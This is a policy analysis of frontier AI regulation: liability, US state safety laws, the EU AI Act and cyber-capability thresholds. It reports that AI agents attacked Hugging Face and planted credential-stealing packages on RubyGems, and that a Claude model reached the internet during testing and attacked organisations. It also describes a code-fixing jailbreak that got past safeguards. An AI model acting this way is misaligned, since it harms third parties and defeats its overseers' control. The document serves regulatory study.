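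Economists have a standard remedy for this problem. If an injurer has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, courts can multiply damages by five to restore the incentive. But in the example above, that would raise a $10 billion claim to $50 billion. Even the developer with $10 billion couldn't pay that, so the higher damages wouldn't strengthen its incentive. This remedy for hidden attacks fails when the possible damage is already near the value of everything the company owns.

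#### What each system costs to run

Courts get involved only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to check safe and dangerous models alike. Shavell (2012) finds that this difference gives negligence liability an inherent enforcement-cost advantage over regulation. But his 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives.

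A cyberattack might cost each of 100,000 people $200, too little for most of them to sue individually. Under California's approach, the state attorney general can bring one case for everyone, which is cheaper than thousands of separate suits. But few companies build frontier models, so regulating them before any harm occurs would cost much less than inspecting every driver. Cost is therefore a weaker argument for relying on liability alone for frontier AI than for most everyday activities.

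In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. This supports leaving most ordinary AI-assisted break-ins to criminal and civil law. But governments have a reason to add duties that apply before harm occurs when an attack could cause more damage than the developer can pay for, or be too well hidden for victims to trace.

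## The case for standing duties on developers

Lawmakers can place continuing obligations on the companies that build frontier models, such as keeping a safety plan, testing for dangers and telling the government when something goes wrong. These duties apply before harm occurs, even when a company has nothing to release, and they don't require the government to rule on each model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind, but only the EU's lets a regulator take a model off the market.

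### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate large developers as businesses, much as US law regulates banks and insurers. Their comparison depends on how quickly a product's risk can change. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators keep watching the bank. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. Fable 5, for example, came back on July 1 with a new classifier, so a verdict on the June 9 version would not have settled whether the July version was safe.

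Some dangers also come from how a company combines its models. One model might be a skilled agent that can't provide dangerous information about biology, while a much weaker one can. A review of either model alone would not show what the two could do together. A developer might also use a model with a hidden flaw to build its next models or guard its network, which would spread the flaw through the company.

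The July attack on Hugging Face supports this part of the argument, because the OpenAI model mainly responsible was unreleased, and a duty to manage the risks of internal use would have covered it.

Supervising the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or offering. Between reports, developers would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This requirement brings back some of the difficulty, since someone still has to judge which gains are substantial.

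The two authors leave open how strict the duties should be. The options they describe range from disclosure rules to the constant inspections and operating licences that govern nuclear power plants. But they think one of the main purposes of any such law, for now, is to help the government and the public find out how large the risks are. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly describes California's law as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

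### Objections to regulating by company

A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. They also expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They seem right, and all three state laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

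Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, supervising only the largest companies would leave much of the danger in place. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and they argue that the leading companies would still need supervision because their models would pose distinctive risks.

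Events since they wrote have strengthened this objection, at least in cybersecurity. By December 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests. Even perfect supervision of its developer, Moonshot, would not control the copies people had already downloaded.

The state laws also depend heavily on safety plans that companies write themselves. If the law requires a company to write a plan and follow it, the company largely sets its own standard, and one that promises little can comply more easily.

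### The three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

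New York and Illinois copied the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are 10²⁶ training operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in yearly revenue for a "large" frontier developer. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

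| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits a year later) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
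| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop the release of a dangerous model | None | None | None |

#### What developers have to do

Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, what it does about models that cross its thresholds, and how it reviews those decisions before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and uses outside testers. These laws therefore take capability into account, but each company sets its own thresholds.

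A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It can do so on the day of release, so states get no time to examine the model first. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large ones face penalties for breaking these rules. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for those penalties.

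#### How New York's law changed

Hochul had signed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. It prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general could seek court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the legal publisher JD Supra reported. The March amendment replaced this text with one modelled on California's, removing both the ban on dangerous releases and the express power to seek court orders. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

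One remaining clause resembles a licence but is closer to business registration than to drug approval. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model, and the law gives the state no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has nearly the same clause.

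New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law's examples are additional reporting and publication requirements, so using this power to block a release would probably be hard to defend in court.

#### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report on the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

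Auditing should make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass a careful audit.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as so similar that they have in effect set a national standard. The second view is more accurate on definitions, since the states use nearly identical wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried that states would count training compute differently, so that a model covered in one state would not be covered in another, but that hasn't happened among these three. The deadlines differ, but a company can satisfy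 all three by meeting the shortest.

#### What counts as an incident

All three states copied the same weakness. A critical safety incident has to fit one of four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
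- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The laws use the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the first three categories therefore require serious harm to have happened already, and that a developer can't apply the fourth with any confidence. A foreign state could steal a model's weights without anyone having to report it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if the agents' deception met the vague fourth test. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained the main model involved with enough compute for the law to apply.

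A California executive order directs state officials to recommend amendments to the law, including a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. In response, the institute proposes that California require reports of observable events, such as a model breaking into a computer by itself, whether or not they cause harm. The proposal would extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models and let the state compel records and testimony. Until legislators act, these laws will provide more information about companies' plans than about their failures.

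### The European Union's rules for models

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The basic test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it, and can then argue that the model is an exception.

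The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may consider factors such as test results, the model's autonomy, the tools the model can use and its number of users. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

A developer of such a model has four main additional duties:

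- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents without undue delay
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. For example, it gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers have owed the underlying duties since August 2, 2025. They don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

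#### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give the evaluators access, which can include source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

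Before imposing such a measure, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise the Commission has to give reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

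The Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The Act selects models for close supervision by their capability, regulates how their developers behave, and keeps a reserve power over release, all under a procedure that developers could read in advance. Supporters of standing duties can cite the Act as evidence that a government can judge both models and companies.

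The Act tells a developer what steps the Commission will follow to withdraw a model, but not how dangerous the model has to be. It allows the Commission to act where "necessary and appropriate" and doesn't specify which test results justify a withdrawal. The stricter requirement of a substantiated concern applies to orders to reduce a risk, but not expressly to withdrawals. The courts may eventually narrow the Commission's discretion, but they haven't yet had a case.

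### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers may concern what happened inside two companies before any release. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent these requests and was still assessing the replies.

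The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by mid-October lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied to these attacks. Their doubts are understandable, since both companies were testing models when the attacks happened. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

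The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the Hugging Face attack gives the Commission some support. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside agents using the unreleased internal model. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Some legal scholars also argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. The Act requires developers to test their models by attacking them, so it would be odd if careless testing fell entirely outside it.

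The case against Anthropic may depend on whether the Claude model involved was already on sale in the EU. If a company used only models it never meant to sell, the exemption would be much harder to overcome. The Act treats "testing in real-world conditions" differently from laboratory research, but it defines such testing as planned trials meant to gather data, and an accidental escape onto the internet doesn't fit that definition well.

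A separate dispute concerns incident reports. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the institute, "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office but not the RubyGems incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials.

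If the Commission loses the argument over research, the EU's duties will not apply to models that never go on sale, because those duties are tied to models on a market. A law that covered the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would be less likely to leave this gap.

### The Fable 5 case under these laws

Only California's law was fully in force in June 2026. The EU's Act already imposed duties on developers, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Suppose, though, that all four laws had applied in full and had covered the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic very likely trained that model with enough compute for the laws to cover it.

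Before June 9, Anthropic would have published its safety framework and filed its registration statements in New York and Illinois. By the day of release, it would have published summaries of its risk assessments for both models. Offering Mythos 5 to selected defenders would count as a release under the state laws, which define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. In the EU, Anthropic would have notified the Commission, tested the model and reduced the risks it found. No law would have required Anthropic to wait for permission before releasing either model.

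**June 11, Amazon's report.** Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the jailbreak to any of the states, because nobody had been hurt and a user had got around the safeguards without any deception by the model. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and expert help for a human only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A criminal who used Fable 5 to find a flaw and then broke in himself would fall outside the definition, even if he did billions of dollars of damage.

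The state laws also contain a limited version of the incremental-risk test. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. Under these laws, Anthropic could have pointed out that some of the flaws in Amazon's samples were already public. Its main argument, that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, wouldn't have counted because both are foundation models.

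Anthropic would still have had to follow its own framework. If it had promised to fix serious jailbreaks within a set time and then refused, a state attorney general could have sued for a penalty. In the EU, a jailbreak demonstrated on sample code probably wouldn't have been a serious incident either. But the Commission could have demanded Amazon's report from Anthropic, if the company had a copy, and tested Fable 5 itself.

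None of the three state laws would have allowed officials to order the June 12 shutdown of Fable 5. A state attorney general could have asked a judge for an order under more general laws, as California has done in its case against OpenAI. The Commission could have required Anthropic to withdraw the model, but even if it had given notice that day, the usual ten working days would have given Anthropic until June 26 to respond. To act the same evening, the Commission would have had to justify treating the matter as an emergency. Its order would have applied only to the EU market, so American users and Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco would have kept access.

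On June 30, Lutnick lifted the US controls in exchange for promises about Anthropic's future conduct. The Commission could have reached a similar settlement through its structured dialogue, perhaps without taking the model offline first. A developer could offer a measure like Anthropic's new classifier during that dialogue.

These laws would have done little to stop foreign military intelligence services from obtaining the models, which was the danger Lutnick named. The state laws let each developer choose its customers, and the EU's Act concerns risks within the EU. The US government would still have needed some other legal power to control who could use Mythos 5.

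Standing duties might have settled more of the dispute over how seriously Anthropic took the jailbreak. An independent auditor's account of how Anthropic had handled earlier jailbreaks would have given officials more reliable evidence than a day of phone calls did.

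## Whether a capability threshold can be measured

The European Commission can test a model before ordering its withdrawal, and the June 2 executive order directed US agencies to choose a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities. Both depend on being able to measure what a model can do. Cybersecurity is a good test case for such measurement because CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published detailed results for leading models in 2026.

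### How evaluators test hacking ability

Some tests are short puzzles, such as capture-the-flag, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many steps across several machines.

The table gives designs and scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Most of the budgets are in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

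| Test | Tasks | Budget | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (CAISI) | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 300 messages per task | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GLM-5.2 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive (CAISI) | 285 difficult puzzles | 1 million tokens per task, counting most input at a discount | GPT-5.5 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6%, Opus 4.8 48.4%, GLM-5.2 39.3% |
| Expert-level puzzles (UK AISI) | The hardest of four levels | 5 attempts of up to 50 million tokens | Mythos Preview 73% |
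| The Last Ones (UK AISI) | One network, 32 steps | 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview finished 3 times and averaged 22 steps |

CAISI runs each model inside a simple agent program that lets the model use tools, read the results and try again. For each ExploitBench task, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it. The test therefore measures how well a model exploits a known flaw, whereas Amazon's report on Fable 5 was mostly about finding flaws. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, counting 16 milestones that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the last milestone.

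CAISI measured the US models' hacking ability with the developers' external filters turned off, but the models were still trained to refuse dangerous requests. CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test models without these filters. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring to supply models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

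CAISI tests safeguards separately, on the versions the public can use. It gave the models 30 openly malicious requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. It also counted how many messages a model completed on ten ExploitBench tasks before refusing to continue. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests but none of the ten tasks, perhaps because those tasks had no stated criminal purpose.

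### Chance and the choice of tasks

Suppose a law restricts any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks on a test, and one model's true success rate is 48%. On a test of 100 tasks, it will solve 48 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 100 × 0.48 × 0.52). About 38% of the time, it will solve 50 or more and be wrongly restricted. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the chance of this error falls to about 11%. Getting it below 5% would take about 1,700 tasks.

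Existing tests are much smaller than that. Only eight of the 70 puzzles that AISI uses to compare models over time are expert-level, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's expert-level score. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, but all 41 ExploitBench flaws are in one piece of software. A model that is good at attacking that software may be less good at attacking a bank.

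Opus 4.8 comes close to the imaginary model. It scored 48.4% on CTF-Archive with a standard error of 3 points, too close to a 50% threshold to say with confidence which side it was on. On ExploitBench it was clearly below 50%. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but lost to it by a wide margin on ExploitBench, so a regulator's choice of test could determine which of the two it restricted.

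A model's score on the same test can also differ between reports. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in early July. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for GLM-5.2 in their assessment of Kimi K3 and did not explain the difference. A threshold of 22% would have covered GLM-5.2 based only on the second report.

These errors matter much less when the gap is large. Mythos Preview beat GLM-5.2 by about 36 points on ExploitBench, with standard errors of about one point. Current tests can show that one model is far ahead of another, but they can't reliably tell whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it.

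### Attempts, budgets and software

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A rule therefore has to specify whether it counts the average attempt or the best one. The best attempt matters more if an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, but the average is more informative if the first failure would alert the victim's security team. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

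Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The difference could be due to chance, because a model with an unchanging success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about 27% of such trials, and six times or more in about 26%. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before. Both versions had the same name, so a regulator that tested only the first would have missed the change.

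More attempts would be affordable. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. But more runs would only measure more precisely how the model does on one simulated network. Testing it on other networks is probably harder, because experts have to build each one.

The computing budget has an even larger effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a human expert up to about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours, though this is an extrapolation because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so a regulator that stopped every attempt at 10 million would have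 concluded that none of them could do it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. The low end of the curve indicates what people with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded attacker could do. The curve is better evidence than a single score, but legislators setting one threshold would still have to choose a point on it.

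The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing, gives an unusually clear example, though it doesn't test anything dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). If the law had set a threshold of 80%, the model would have been below it with the first setup and above it with the second.

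ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard one, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the adapted one, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapted setup cost $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

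An attacker will use whichever setup works best, so a regulator should probably test the model with that setup. But someone may publish a better one a month after release, which would raise the model's score even though the model hasn't changed.

### Which score is dangerous

Someone also has to decide how high a score is too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in leading companies' safety policies. OpenAI's "High" level includes models that can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Neither definition contains a test score, and a model could meet the first without meeting the second. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

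Anterola and colleagues would convert capability into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They do this with and without the model and take the difference. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model, counting public hosted access as 1, restricted access as less than 1 and open weights as potentially more than 1.

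Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, each success costs $1 million, and a model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. That is 100 more successful attacks and $100 million in extra harm a year. If releasing the model only to trusted partners multiplies the extra harm by 0.1, it falls to $10 million.

This method usefully counts access as well as ability, but its inputs are very uncertain, and the paper presents its own values as illustrations. The paper estimates the world's cybercrime damage at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Estimates like these could help a legislature decide roughly where to put a threshold, but not whether a model slightly above it is more dangerous than one slightly below.

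A threshold tied to one test would also need frequent replacement. In July, the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, achieved by Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. Once leading models all score 100%, the test can still show that they exceed the threshold, but not which is most dangerous.

### What changed before Fable 5 came back

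The Fable 5 case involved a different kind of measurement. Between the June 12 order and the July 1 relaunch, Anthropic changed the safeguards but reported no change to the underlying model's abilities.

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, but it can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and it looks for patterns of misuse, so a persistent user might be caught. But the reported block rate covers one known technique, and the company didn't publish the number of trials behind it.

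Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms either, but even a small error rate can affect many people when most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 uses the technique, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 990 that use the technique and 9,990 harmless ones. Users whose harmless requests were flagged would still get an answer, but from the weaker Opus 4.8.

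Some false alarms are hard to avoid because the technique resembled a harmless use. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards by asking Fable 5 to fix code, and Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws in code among the harmless uses its classifiers should allow.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's summary includes no scores. This assessment is also hard to reconcile with the shutdown, because it means CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had alarmed the government.

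In practice, the government was regulating how much of a model's ability each group of users could reach, rather than capability or the quality of safeguards alone. Capability probably explains why officials were watching these two models, but it can't explain why they lifted the controls, because it hadn't changed. Fable 5 came back with a better filter and some promises from Anthropic. Mythos 5 came back with its cybersecurity filters still off, but only for organisations on an approved list.

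GPT-5.6 is closer to a pure capability case because officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch before anyone had reported a jailbreak. But the government was still limiting who could use the model while it did more testing.

If safeguards decide the outcome, regulators have to measure them too, and that is harder than measuring capability. Finding a jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may have looked in the wrong places. If 1,000 randomly chosen attempts all fail, regulators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed. But attackers build on attempts that nearly worked and share the results, so their attempts aren't random.

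### A draft scale for jailbreaks

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
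| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A technique that works on the first or second try |
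| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower that level, but they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

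A jailbreak's severity rating needs a date, as does an incremental-risk test, because the risk a jailbreak adds depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

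If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though it led to two products going offline. An official who disputed the comparison would give a different score on the first axis and might reach a very different rating. The scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed, but it doesn't settle who should do the scoring or what a government may do at each level.

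### Working with an imprecise line

Regulators in other fields also rely on imperfect measurements, and one way they allow for the error is with a safety margin. If the danger begins at a true success rate of 50%, a regulator could act on any score of 42 or more out of 100. This would catch a model exactly at the danger point about 96% of the time, but it would also catch a model with a true rate of 45% about three-quarters of the time. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off when it sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless.

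Tiers reduce the harm from each mistake. For example, a score between 40% and 60% could lead to more testing and a staged release, and only a higher score would lead to a restriction. A model could still land in the wrong tier by chance, but its developer would face a few extra weeks of tests instead of losing the product. The tiers could also account for safeguards and access, so that a capable model with weak filters would face stricter limits than the same model with strong ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists numerical risk tiers and models of specific scenarios among recent proposals for making capability thresholds more reliable.

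Repeated tests help if the rules fix their number in advance. Otherwise a developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. A model with a true success rate of 52% would score below 50 on about 31% of 100-task tests. If its developer could take three fresh tests and submit the lowest score, that score would be below 50 67% of the time. Testers also need to repeat the work after release, because developers update models and other people write better software to run them. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a meaningful result.

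Experts can consider evidence that a score leaves out, such as whether a model succeeded only because the network had no defenders. UK AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as "a precise measure of AI capability". Experts can also weigh how much a model helps defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says companies must consider this because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders.

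Experts disagree, and a developer can't check an expert's judgement the way it can rerun a test. Moussouris thought Amazon's findings were routine, while the administration treated them as grounds for a shutdown. If testers had to publish their results and reasons, outsiders could at least tell whether such a dispute was about what the model could do or about how much risk to accept. Outsiders can't currently do that because the federal cyber benchmark is classified.

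## Whether developers can foresee an intervention

Developers can plan around an imprecise threshold if they know roughly which models it covers and what will happen to those models. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI knew very little about either.

An intervention is predictable if a developer could have worked out beforehand that the government was likely to restrict its model, and on what terms. Four tests help to judge this:

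- The government has published its criteria, so a developer can compare its own model with them.
- The developer gets enough notice to respond before it loses a product or a launch date.
- Officials treat similar models alike.
- Officials give reasons that people outside the government can check.

A government can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it could give every company a month's warning before intervening, but act under a rule it has kept secret.

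### The June interventions

The last column of the table covers open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but nobody has shown that it matched Mythos 5's full abilities.

| Test | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Comparable open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | None | None |
| Advance notice | A few hours | A few hours | Some, before launch | No intervention |
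| Like treatment | No. Other models that could find the same flaws stayed online | Partly. GPT-5.6 got a request, Mythos 5 an order | Partly. From June 26, both it and Mythos 5 went only to cleared organisations | No. They stayed available |
| Reasons outsiders can check | Partly. Anthropic described Amazon's report, but the government published no evidence | No. Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts | No. An unnamed source cited "Mythos-like" capability | No public explanation |

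Anthropic was better placed than almost any other company to foresee the order. It had worked with officials since April on the approach behind the June 2 executive order. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before launch that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the two models without finding a universal jailbreak. But neither the policy work nor the testing showed that a narrower jailbreak would be enough to take both models offline.

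The government's defence is that it gave warning. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a Politico report in which an unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A few hours may be enough to switch off a model, but not to reproduce a jailbreak, train a new classifier and show that it works, which took Anthropic more than two weeks.

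OpenAI faced less disruption because the request came before launch, when no customer depended on GPT-5.6. But the request still upset its plans. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch".

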